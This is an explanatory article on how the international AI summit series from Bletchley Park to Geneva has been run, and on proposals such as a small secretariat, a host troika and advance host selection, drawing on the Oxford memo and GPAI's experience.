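# Proposals for a secretariat, steering group or host troika for the AI summit series

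## How the AI summits have been run without a standing body

The AI summit series is a set of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Four have taken place, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and a fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers attend. The summits usually produce a non-binding declaration and some voluntary promises by governments and companies.

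The series has no founding text, members, staff or budget of its own. Each host government runs its summit with its own officials and finds the money itself. Since early 2025, researchers and civil society groups have proposed permanent structures for the series, ranging from a small office to a written charter. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

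The British government organised the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It invited 27 countries and the European Union, and all of them, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2025). A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed a separate statement on safety testing. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, led the British work on the summit.

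South Korea and Britain jointly organised the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They kept the same 28 participants and format, except that the leaders met by video. De Zoete was Britain's co-lead negotiator, or "sherpa", the usual word for a leader's personal representative in preparing a summit. The main result was a set of safety commitments by AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

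France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. According to Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit Where Do We Go From Here*, summit envoy Anne Bouverot led the preparations with a steering committee and working groups on five themes. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, had a seat on that committee. Shortly before the event, Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90 countries to attend. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott counts 58 national signatures on the final statement, which the United States refused to sign.

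India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Its government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, accredited events run by outside organisations, and opened the summit to the general public. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) that more than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the declaration.

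Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the event, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The gap between summits has grown each time, from just over six months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. There was little need for a body to keep the work going over six months, but sixteen months is long enough for ministers and their staff to leave their posts.

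### How a government becomes host

No rule determines who hosts the next summit. Velasco and colleagues call the selection of hosts ad hoc, and the record supports this description. Each time, a government has volunteered and been announced as host at one of the two previous summits.

| Summit | How and when the host emerged | Months from announcement to summit |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | The British government announced it at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 6 |
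| Paris, February 2025 | The British government announced it at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Prime Minister Narendra Modi offered to host while in Paris, February 2025 | 12 |
| Geneva, June 2027 | The Swiss president announced it in New Delhi, February 2026 | 16 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2028 | The Emirati government announced it in New Delhi, February 2026 | 23 or more, depending on the date |

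A keen host can give itself more time than the figures suggest. A Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, said in Paris in February 2025 that his country was interested in hosting. Four months later the cabinet told two ministries to start preparing and to work with India, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). By January 2026 the preparations were complete and the money was in place. Even so, the cabinet left the final decision to the New Delhi summit without saying who would make it, according to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Switzerland was ready to host.

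The host for 2028 is less clear, because the sources describe it differently. On 4 February 2026, twelve days before the New Delhi summit opened, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed Geneva for 2027 and the UAE for 2028 in *Abdullah bin Zayed meets Swiss Confederation President* (2026). During the summit, the UAE announced that it would co-chair the Geneva meeting and host the one after, according to Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). Swissinfo (2026), reporting Parmelin's speech at the summit, also named the UAE as the 2028 host. But in March, Hickok and colleagues treated the Emirati roles as unconfirmed. In May, Swiss officials told an online workshop that the UAE and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting future summits, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). In July, *The Future of the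 AI Summit Series*, a follow-up by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), referred to the announcement of hosts through 2028.

The UAE has announced that it will host in 2028. The Swiss officials' remark about Japan did not specify a year, so it need not conflict with that announcement. No body exists that could confirm or reject the UAE's claim, so it is about as firm as any government's claim to a future summit in this series can be. The UAE's claim to co-chair Geneva is weaker. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation* reports only a Swiss "interest in partnering", and the Swiss government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists only the cabinet's delegate and Swiss federal departments as preparing the event.

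### What the host decides, and what nobody keeps

A host can run its summit almost as it likes. It picks the name, which often sets the subject. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the French switch from "safety" to "action" as the clearest sign of a turn towards AI adoption. The host also draws up the guest list, sets the programme, chooses who prepares the meeting, and decides how much access outside groups have to ministers. Hickok and colleagues write that in New Delhi, civil society groups had sessions on the main programme but could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke.

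This freedom has advantages, which Velasco and colleagues acknowledge even though they want more structure. A government that can shape a summit around its own priorities has a reason to have its head of government support it, and leaders' attention prompts other governments and companies to make commitments. Holding summits regularly has also partly substituted for a permanent office. In Seoul, companies agreed to present their risk management frameworks at the Paris summit, which gave them a deadline without staff to enforce it.

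The Paris summit gave little prominence to the International AI Safety Report. Governments had commissioned this review of the scientific evidence at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the work. The Paris organisers moved a panel on its findings to a side event and took panels on AI safety off the official programme at the last minute, according to *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), a note by the consultancy DGA Group. Knott notes that the signatories' final statement did not mention the report at all. No rule prevented France from doing this. A small administrative office would not have prevented it either, because the French government knew about the report and had other priorities.

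Other losses are more mundane and probably easier to repair. When a summit closes, its papers stay with the government that held it. The results of the Indian working groups, for example, are on an Indian government website. Contacts leave with the people who made them. De Zoete, who had worked on both the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, left his government post in July 2024, seven months before the Paris summit. A new host can consult its predecessors, and Switzerland did work with India, but this depends on their goodwill and on the right people still being in their posts.

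Commitments from earlier summits are the most easily neglected, because the government that collected them has no further role and the next host never asked for them. Hickok and colleagues find no mechanism for tracking from one summit to the next whether anyone has kept their commitments. They work for two organisations that want civil society to have more say in the summits, and part of their complaint is that they struggle to plan for events whose hosts and agendas emerge late. However, the Oxford follow-up of July 2026 gives the same basic facts. Hickok and colleagues write that the series has no central secretariat, and Velasco and colleagues write that it has an "ad hoc" one, but both are describing a temporary team inside the host government.

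In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, an outside coalition, pledged to do part of a standing body's work by tracking progress on past and future summit commitments. It can publish what it finds, but no government or company has to answer its questions.

### The Oxford memo

The most detailed answer to these problems is a paper by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (the Oxford memo). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The memo compares ways of choosing hosts, staffing a secretariat, selecting participants, setting the agenda and timing the meetings, and recommends one option for each.

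The memo by Velasco and colleagues has thirty authors. They come from universities and think tanks in Britain, France, Canada, the United States, Switzerland and China, including Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. Two worked for Google DeepMind, the only developer of leading AI models on the list, and the memo would give such companies a place beside the core group of governments. Bengio is also an author. Organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed the text, and de Zoete is one of the memo's four primary authors.

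The memo therefore draws on an unusual amount of first-hand knowledge. However, its judgement that the first two summits were successful comes partly from a man who helped to run both.

As far as the text shows, no government commissioned or endorsed the paper, and its authors state that it is a policy briefing, not academic research. They add that, given their number, "authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation", so one cannot infer that the Chinese scholars favour a fixed membership or that the Google DeepMind staff favour a secretariat, let alone that their employers do. The July 2026 follow-up, which repeats the main proposals, has fourteen signatories, including ten of the original authors. De Zoete and the five authors from Chinese institutions did not sign it.

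### Four devices, from the mildest to the strongest

The proposals rely on four basic mechanisms. For a host, they differ in how much discretion each would take from it.

A secretariat takes the least control from the host. It is a standing office that handles logistics, records and follow-up between meetings, while the host still decides the summit's name, agenda and guests. In the hybrid form that the Oxford memo recommends, the current host's staff join a small permanent team for each summit. A fully independent secretariat, housed in an international organisation, would constrain the host more, because its staff could follow up commitments the host would rather ignore.

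A host troika (from the Russian for a set of three) is a coordinating group of the previous, current and next host. How much control the current host gives up depends on what the three agree to share. If they only exchange notes and telephone numbers, it gives up none. But Velasco and colleagues also describe versions in which the three settle the guest list jointly or write a common eighteen-month agenda, as successive presidencies of the Council of the European Union do. In those versions, the host must negotiate decisions it now makes alone.

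A steering committee would be a standing committee of member governments that sets priorities across several summits. It would give a say to governments that are not hosting any of the summits, and each host would receive part of its agenda already set. Someone would first have to decide which governments are members. The steering committee that France assembled for Paris was a panel that advised one host on one summit.

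The most far-reaching option is a founding charter, an agreed text that states a forum's purpose, members and rules. It need not be a treaty. A host that dropped a subject or changed the guest list would then be going against a text it had accepted. The Oxford memo does not ask for a charter by name, but it argues that the series would have a stronger mandate if the participating countries explicitly agreed on one. Most international bodies start with such a text. The United Nations climate convention, for example, set up the secretariat that now organises the yearly climate conferences. The AI summits started with meetings instead, so governments already used to working without a charter would have to be persuaded to adopt one.

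The arrangements would rank differently by expense and effort. A troika needs no staff, premises or budget, so Velasco and colleagues place it at the lowest level of institutionalisation, below even a small hybrid secretariat. A secretariat needs salaries, and therefore some agreement about who pays them, before it takes over any decisions from a host.

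## The proposal for a small permanent secretariat

Calls to give the AI summits a secretariat began before the Paris summit. In January 2025, *The AI Action Summit and beyond* suggested permanent staff as one possible feature of a more structured series. Civil society authors wrote it as a guest post for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. A few weeks later, Velasco and colleagues worked out in the Oxford memo what a secretariat might look like.

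### Three sizes of office

The memo sets out three arrangements, with these benefits and costs:

| Arrangement | How it works | Benefits | Costs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host does almost everything, perhaps with a small working group | Cheap; adapts quickly to new priorities; the host keeps its freedom | Patchy records; lost knowledge; uneven support; harder with many members | G7, G20 |
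| Hybrid secretariat | A core team stays for several summits and works with staff whom each host appoints | Some institutional memory; stable operations; room to grow | Continuing need for money and coordination; possibly slower to respond than a host's own staff | The OECD's support for the G20 |
| Formal secretariat | An independent office has its own funding, staff and decision-making, often within an international organisation | Strongest continuity; specialist staff; a neutral authority to follow up commitments | Expensive; complex to negotiate; less flexible; the organisation that houses it may gain influence | The UN and ASEAN secretariats |

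The AI summits already run on light coordination. This works for the G7, a group of seven large economies, because officials informally pass on enough knowledge from one presidency to the next. Velasco and colleagues suspect that it works less well as a group grows, and the AI summits have grown a good deal since Bletchley Park.

A formal secretariat would require governments to pay for an institution and negotiate its terms before they knew how much they wanted from the summits. The proposal is therefore to start with a small core team. Governments could use the first few years to build trust, judge whether the summits are worthwhile and find out what kind of support they need. If the summits took on more members or subjects, the team could be given more staff and a wider mandate.

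Under the memo's timetable, governments would begin setting up the office within six months, write standard handover procedures within a year, and then consider whether the office needed more support. On that schedule, work would have started by August 2025.

The memo offers less evidence for the hybrid than for either alternative. Its one example is the OECD's work for the G20, which it calls controversial. There, an established organisation lends its own salaried staff to a forum that has refused to create a secretariat. That is weak evidence that governments could set up and sustain a free-standing team of four or five people. The prospect of gradual growth may also put some governments off, because officials who have watched small offices become large ones might refuse to create even the first post.

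Part of the case has also changed since the memo appeared. Velasco and colleagues worried that the pace of summits at the time, roughly one every six months, would strain organisers who had no permanent support. Hosts now have more than a year to prepare, which eases the strain but also means that each host depends on records and people from longer ago.

### What the staff would do

Velasco and colleagues describe the secretariat's job in general terms. The staff would handle logistics, keep records, track commitments, manage communication between participants and help coordinate agendas. They would also take on some of the host's work, which matters most to governments with small budgets.

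Every host so far has been a large economy that can run a major conference without outside help. But Kenya was among the possible hosts that emerged when organisers polled more than 800 people at the Athens Roundtable, an AI policy conference, and consulted experts before the Paris summit, according to the guest post on the OECD site. A government in Kenya's position might find hosting realistic only with help from an experienced team that brought contact lists, sample budgets and a planning calendar.

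Tracking commitments is the least clear of these duties. It could be clerical: the staff would list each promise, ask the government or company concerned what it had done, and publish the reply. It could also mean judging whether the promise had been kept, as a civil society tracker did when it found that only six of the sixteen companies in the Seoul agreement had fully complied, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). (The ITU is the UN agency for digital technology.)

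A small team that answered to the host could do the clerical part of tracking commitments, but it would struggle to publish a critical assessment of that host or of the governments that paid its salaries. Comparing the three arrangements, Velasco and colleagues list the authority to follow up on commitments as a benefit of the formal secretariat, which they do not recommend for now. A government that chose the hybrid because it was undemanding should expect weak tracking of commitments.

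### Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva

The number of signatories at the New Delhi and Paris summits is uncertain. For New Delhi, Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) gives 88 in late February, while Hickok and colleagues wrote of more than 90 in March. For Paris, Research ICT Africa gives 61 countries and Knott counts 58. Late signatures or different ways of counting may explain both gaps, but nobody has the job of finding out and publishing one list. That would have been the first task of a three-person secretariat that had worked alongside the Indian organisers in New Delhi and then joined the Swiss team.

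Next they would have collected what the Indian officials knew, including the names of the people who prepared the summit in each capital, the rules for accrediting outside events, and why some working groups produced more than others. The working groups' papers are online, but the contacts and the reasons are mostly in people's memories and emails. They are best recorded in the first few weeks, before those people move to other jobs.

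The list of unfinished business would have taken the longest. In New Delhi, companies made voluntary commitments on AI that works in many languages, with help from expert groups that were set up for that summit. Current AI, a public interest AI initiative with a 400 million dollar investment, came out of the Paris summit, as did a coalition on AI's environmental effects with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 governments. The three staff would have asked each group for a progress report in autumn 2026, chased missing replies over the winter, and given the Swiss a short paper on each initiative in time for the final negotiations.

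Without such a team, the Swiss have to ask for all this themselves. They are well placed to ask, since they began working with India long before the New Delhi summit. India can pass on what it knows about its own summit, but it has less reason to report what became of promises made in Paris or Seoul, and it may not know. The losses also build up from one host to the next, since by 2028 the UAE will be relying on whatever the Swiss thought worth asking for.

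Outside groups have filled some of the gap. After New Delhi, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and human rights groups, held a debrief call for non-governmental participants. It also planned a session with the Swiss government at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, to look back at 2026 and ahead to 2027, according to its *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*. Such meetings can pass on what campaigners and academics learned in New Delhi, but not correspondence between governments, which the organisers never saw.

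A three-person team would probably have saved the Swiss some months of work on the Geneva summit and kept some older commitments from being neglected, but it could not have made the Swiss put any of those commitments on the agenda.

### Is the missing office to blame?

In a March 2026 article for the website Tech Policy Press, Hickok and colleagues argue that the summits have weak continuity partly because they lack a central secretariat, a governing framework and a coordinating body. In their view, this "institutional vacuum" means that nobody can predict what will carry over from one host to the next. The four authors work for the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi.

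The diagnosis is plausible, but the examples given for it support a committee of governments more than a secretariat. Hickok and colleagues complain that governments choose hosts by no visible procedure and that no agenda covers several years. A small secretariat would not choose the hosts or set the agenda. It could publish the name of the next host promptly, but only after governments had agreed on one.

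The two organisations set out their wishes more fully in Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, a three-page brief published a few days after the New Delhi summit. Its ten recommendations do not include a secretariat, but they would require a good deal of secretarial work. The brief recommends that organisers publish a roadmap of the process and a calendar of consultations, keep written submissions in a public repository, and explain how those submissions affected the outcome. It also recommends that they help participants from poorer countries with visas and travel, and review progress on past commitments before announcing new ones.

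A well-organised host could do most of this with its own staff and a good website. Reviewing past commitments is harder, because the review covers summits that other governments ran. The coordination requested in the brief with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is also harder. The Dialogue is a separate series of meetings that started in Geneva in July 2026 and will continue in New York in May 2027, the month before the Swiss summit.

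A shared archive would meet some of these needs more cheaply. The OECD guest post recommends a central online platform for discussions, decisions and action points because the summits have no central institution. Each host could pass the platform on to the next, but somebody would still have to keep it up to date between summits.

### The "reverse path"

Most secretariats are created by a founding agreement. The AI summit series began with meetings instead, so Velasco and colleagues call creating a secretariat at this stage a "reverse path". Starting with meetings kept initial costs low and left everyone free to experiment. Britain, for example, could choose whom to invite to Bletchley Park without first agreeing on members or a budget.

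The paper warns that the same choice may complicate later negotiations as more issues and participants are added. It gives little detail, but the history of the summits suggests several reasons why the warning is right.

One difficulty is that it is unclear which governments should be members. Governments that sign an organisation's founding agreement become its members, but the AI summits have had guests, many more of them in New Delhi than at Bletchley Park. Before anyone could hire staff, these governments would have to agree on which of them would supervise the office and which would fund it, which is much harder than agreeing on office space.

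A government also loses very little by rejecting a secretariat for the AI summits, because the Swiss will hold the next summit anyway and pay for it. By contrast, a government that rejects the terms of a new organisation risks having no organisation at all. Each government can reasonably hope that others will fund the office, and those that have already claimed a future summit have some freedom to protect.

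A secretariat would also need a defined purpose, and the theme of the summits has moved from safety to action to impact. A government that came to Bletchley Park to discuss dangerous capabilities may not want to pay for following up promises on languages or energy use, and one that joined in New Delhi may not want to fund follow-up on safety testing.

One advantage of setting up a secretariat late is that, after four summits, governments know what gets lost between one and the next, whereas the founders of a new organisation have to guess. An early agreement also does not settle matters permanently, as the experience of another AI forum shows.

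### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) followed the usual path of having an existing organisation host its secretariat. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI in June 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical AI projects. The OECD announced the same day that it would host the secretariat (OECD, 2020). This arrangement was meant to connect GPAI's technical work with the OECD's work on AI policy, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). The United States supported the choice of the OECD. It had joined GPAI partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI*.

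Unlike the Oxford memo, GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) spell out a secretariat's duties. The secretariat planned the meetings of ministers and officials, prepared papers and minutes, and kept the official correspondence. It answered questions from members and the public, ran the election of the next chair, gathered background on countries that wanted to join, and reported on its own budget. It did not work on the substance of the experts' projects, which had support from separate centres in member countries.

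GPAI's chair changed every year, and the government holding it normally hosted that year's summit with the secretariat's help. Velasco and colleagues class this arrangement as a formal secretariat, but its division of labour is close to what they want from a hybrid. GPAI is therefore better evidence for their proposal than the OECD's work for the G20.

The members were supposed to pay for the secretariat in equal shares, each 54,000 euros a year by 2024. But the contributions were voluntary, and the terms made the secretariat's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

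The hosting agreement caused more trouble than the money. According to GPAI (2024), the original agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, so the members extended the agreement by six months. A group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024 and proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or merging GPAI's work with the OECD's. GPAI's members chose the merger. Their officials approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment. The extension ended on 30 June.

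The merger made the secretariat cheaper and ended the overlap between two offices that worked on similar subjects. Most of the money now comes from the OECD's core budget for AI, and members that do not already contribute to the OECD's core budget pay a fee, initially set at 20,000 euros a year. GPAI's secretariat was confident in these savings, which is unsurprising because it drafted the proposal and was already inside the OECD.

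The negotiation over where to house the secretariat also changed GPAI itself, which gave up some independence in return. Its publications used to carry a notice that it was a separate entity from the OECD, but they now carry both logos. OECD rules govern its budget and procedures. Most decisions used to need a two-thirds majority, whereas the merged partnership works by consensus. The OECD was still arranging for nationals of every GPAI member to be able to apply for jobs in the secretariat.

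The merged partnership has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Its members do not include China or seven other countries that took part at Bletchley Park: Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the UAE, which expects to host the AI summit in 2028. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI and get the consent of every member.

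Velasco and colleagues use China's absence from the OECD to show how the choice of host institution can damage trust in a secretariat. GPAI's experience supports this, though it also shows that an OECD office can serve governments outside the organisation, since India chaired GPAI at the time of the merger and is not an OECD member either. But India was a founding member of GPAI and had accepted the arrangement from the start. China would be asked to trust an office inside an organisation it cannot supervise, after taking part for three years in AI summits that had no secretariat.

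### Who pays, who employs the staff, and where they sit

The Oxford memo answers none of these questions for the hybrid team. It notes only that the team would need continuing funds.

The secretariat would cost little. The memo suggests sixteen possible core members, and if each paid GPAI's old share of 54,000 euros, the office would have 864,000 euros a year. At an assumed 150,000 euros a post, including travel and overheads, that would pay for five people. At the newer GPAI fee of 20,000 euros, it would pay for two. Any one of the sixteen could cover the whole cost, but the office would then appear to belong to that government. It is difficult to get governments to commit money for several years because the series has no members, so no one is obliged to contribute.

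The staff would also need an employer, because the summits are not a legal entity and cannot sign contracts or rent an office. Governments could lend officials, as GPAI's rules allowed, which would be the quickest way to start. But officials on loan usually leave after a few years, taking with them the institutional memory the office is supposed to preserve. An international organisation could employ people for longer, under its own rules on pay and nationality.

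Basing the secretariat at the United Nations would avoid the OECD's main drawback, which is that China is not a member. However, the UN already has its own AI dialogue to run, so it would be supporting two processes that compete for ministers' time. A national ministry could house the team immediately, but other governments might doubt its neutrality.

Yet one product of the summits has staff in such a place. When Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley Park, it supplied a secretariat from its own AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI and has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. Britain agreed with the other participating countries to continue in this role "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed" (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The secretariat was still there a year later (Office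 of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The report's second edition lists fourteen people in the secretariat, nine at the British institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One of the five, Benjamin Prud'homme, also co-wrote the Oxford memo.

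One function can therefore have staff without the whole series having them, and Britain did not need a vote, a charter or a membership list to provide them. China is among the more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated experts to advise on the report, even though the staff are based in Britain. The United States is not on the printed list. It probably helps that the independent writers have full control of the text and make no policy recommendations.

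The same model would suit an archive or a contact list, which a willing government could maintain for everyone. It would work less well for tracking commitments. The report's staff help scientists assess evidence about AI, but a tracking office would assess governments, and few governments would accept a verdict from an office inside another government. Even for the report, the arrangement depends on Britain's continued goodwill, and more than two years after the Bletchley Park summit the secretariat still had no permanent home.

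## The proposal for a group of past, present and next hosts

A host troika would avoid most of the problems that a secretariat raises. It needs no staff or office, and only three governments have to agree to it. The Oxford memo recommends a troika alongside the small secretariat it proposes. But the memo gives the troika different jobs in different places, some far more demanding for the host than others.

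### Who would sit on it

When a summit closes, its host becomes the troika's previous host, the next host becomes the current one, and a newly chosen government joins as the next host. The longest-serving member leaves. Each government therefore stays for three rounds of preparation, which would take four years if summits stayed sixteen months apart.

If the AI summits had worked this way from the start, the seats would have gone to these governments:

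| Summit in preparation | Previous host | Current host | Next host | Could the next host have joined at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Britain | South Korea | France | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | South Korea | France | India | No, India offered to host only at the Paris summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | France | India | Switzerland | Only informally, since Switzerland was interested but unconfirmed |
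| Geneva, June 2027 | India | Switzerland | UAE | Yes, if the others accepted the UAE's announcement |

The memo does not explain how the three hosts would make decisions. A majority vote would allow the previous and next hosts to overrule the government that was paying for the summit, while a unanimity rule would give each of them a veto. Since Velasco and colleagues leave hosts "final authority over their summit's deliverables", they probably intend the current host to consult the other two and then decide.

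The host would also keep its budget and staff and still choose the summit's name. Swiss officials chose "Geneva AI Summit" because they felt it reflected their neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). A troika would have had no reason to interfere with that choice.

The memo is less clear about who would write the agenda. Its table of recommendations has three consecutive hosts planning it together, with guidance from a steering committee. Its chapter on agendas lets that committee, made up of the leading AI countries, set the part on advanced AI. The memo also mentions a "steering group" that would work with past, present and future hosts, but doesn't specify who else would belong to it. Governments that adopted the whole package would have to decide which of these bodies would make the final decision on the agenda.

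### Handover, guest list or shared programme

The least demanding role for a troika is to pass on knowledge. Officials from the three governments would meet or call each other regularly, and the previous host would hand over its contacts, papers and experience. Velasco and colleagues treat this as a form of light coordination and cite the G20, the group of major economies, as the model. But governments that talk regularly might still not write down what the host after them will need.

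The three hosts in a troika could also draw up the guest list jointly. According to the memo, this would give the organisers of the next summit between six months and a year to prepare. It could also bring some stability to a series that went from 28 participants in Seoul to about 90 invited countries in Paris. However, governments also use invitations as a tool of foreign policy, and joint selection would expose the list to the disputes of three governments instead of one. For example, a host that wanted to invite a rival of its predecessor would first have to negotiate with that predecessor.

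A shared programme is the most demanding option. It is modelled on the Council of the EU, which governments chair for six months each, with three successive presidencies agreeing a joint eighteen-month programme. Under the memo's version, three successive summit hosts would agree on core topics, priorities and intended results, though each would still choose particular priorities for its own summit. Companies, campaigners and other governments could then plan ahead. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that this would take close coordination, that a large country might dominate its partners, and that hosts would have less room to respond to new developments. They therefore want the programme to be reviewed regularly.

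The EU is a poor guide to how easily this would work. Its three presidencies form a fixed group that starts and finishes together, while a troika would gain a new member after every summit who had not agreed to the existing programme. EU governments also know the order of presidencies years ahead and have a permanent Council secretariat to help with drafting.

The eighteen-month period no longer fits the summit schedule either. At the pace of 2024, it would have covered two or three summits. A programme adopted at the end of the New Delhi summit would expire in August 2027, two months after the Geneva summit and before the 2028 summit. Covering all three hosts would take about two years or more, and few governments could say now which AI problems will matter most by then.

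### Choosing hosts two years ahead

If summits are a year apart, the troika that forms when one closes includes the government that will host in two years, so that government must already have been chosen. This is a practical reason for the memo's rule that governments should choose each host two years in advance.

In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a January 2025 article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues call for hosts to be chosen two summits ahead, as happened at Bletchley Park with Seoul and Paris. Four of its five authors also worked on the Oxford memo, so the article is not independent support for the memo.

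It is safer to choose hosts a set number of summits ahead than a set number of years ahead, now that the gaps between summits exceed a year. If the 2028 summit took place in June, a host chosen two years earlier would join the troika four months after the New Delhi summit. By then, many of the Indian officials with useful knowledge might have left their posts.

India's twelve months' notice was half of what the memo recommends. Switzerland officially had sixteen months, but its cabinet's early decision gave it almost two years, and the UAE will have at least 23 months. Notice periods have therefore lengthened without a rule requiring it. Velasco and colleagues also wanted governments to designate the next three hosts within six months of the memo. It took about a year for India, Switzerland and the UAE all to come forward, and no one voted on them.

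The memo's method of selecting hosts is harder to defend than its timetable. Hosting would rotate between regions. Within each region, members of a core group of leading AI countries could bid, and the core group would then vote. Bidding would show whether a government had the money and a serious plan, but Velasco and colleagues concede that it favours rich countries and can cause political tension.

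Switzerland is not among the sixteen core members that the memo suggests, so it could not have bid for the Geneva summit, even though the memo also says the choice of host should favour neutral venues. The list has no African member either, so no African country could bid if the rotation reached Africa, which the memo mentions as a possible region. The sixteen names are only a suggestion, and a longer list would solve this problem, but the rule as written would exclude some of the governments most useful as hosts.

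The core group might have helped with the 2028 summit. The UAE and Japan, both on the memo's list, had expressed interest in hosting. If they had wanted the same year, the group could have compared their plans and voted. At present, the government that announces first has the advantage.

### Hosts have worked together in pairs

No three hosts have announced a troika, but pairs of hosts have cooperated before every summit since Bletchley Park.

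Britain and South Korea went furthest in sharing responsibility for a summit when they hosted the Seoul summit together. Velasco and colleagues use it as their example of joint hosting, which they say provides continuity but risks deadlock if the partners disagree. Britain helped run the event as well as giving advice, so it had more responsibility than a previous host would have in a troika. The two governments kept the participants and format of the first summit, the kind of continuity a joint guest list is meant to produce. France, which already knew it would host next, was not a co-organiser.

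In Paris, the co-chair was India, which went on to host the next summit, rather than South Korea, which had hosted the previous one. A month before Paris, Dennis and colleagues could say only that India's role as co-chair might signal that it would host next. Co-chairing gave India a close view of a large summit shortly before it had to organise one, but South Korea had no comparable role.

Switzerland then worked with India for about eight months before the New Delhi summit. The Swiss government described this as close collaboration, without saying what the two sides had exchanged. NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India* reports that Bernard Maissen, head of the Swiss communications office, was keen at the summit to learn from the Indian organisers. *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026) records that his colleague Thomas Schneider publicly supported India's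 chosen themes on Switzerland's behalf.

These pairs did some of what a troika would do, and they may have been enough for a simple handover. They are weaker at preserving knowledge beyond one handover. Switzerland can tell the UAE what it learned from India, but the UAE will hear only what the Swiss remember and think relevant. The arrangements also depend on two governments getting on well, and a future host could decline to consult anyone.

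Dennis and colleagues propose making co-hosting permanent, for a different reason. They think it may be important for hosts to have leading AI companies, which would exclude most countries, so they suggest that a leading AI state and another country run each summit together. This would widen the choice of hosts, but it would improve continuity only if one partner had hosted the previous summit or would host the next one.

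### India, Switzerland and the UAE

In February 2026 the three governments could have formed a troika without arranging a special meeting. Parmelin talked to Modi and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi in New Delhi, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026). A short joint statement naming an official from each country would have been enough to start it.

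The Indian organisers could then have briefed the Swiss and Emirati teams together during the spring. The three might also have agreed to invite every signatory of the New Delhi declaration to the next two summits. Neither step would have required much compromise.

A shared programme would have been harder, though India, Switzerland and the UAE had some common ground. India had promised the first global AI summit in the Global South, with an emphasis on inclusive growth, people-centred innovation and sustainable development, according to the Consulate General of India, Chicago's *India to host AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025). Parmelin said in October that Switzerland would build on India's work for under-represented countries through the International Computation and AI Network, which promotes AI research and a fairer spread of its benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President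 Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026) reports that the UAE presents itself as a centre of advanced technology and a promoter of international cooperation. All three seem likely to have been able to support work on wider access to computing power and research through 2028.

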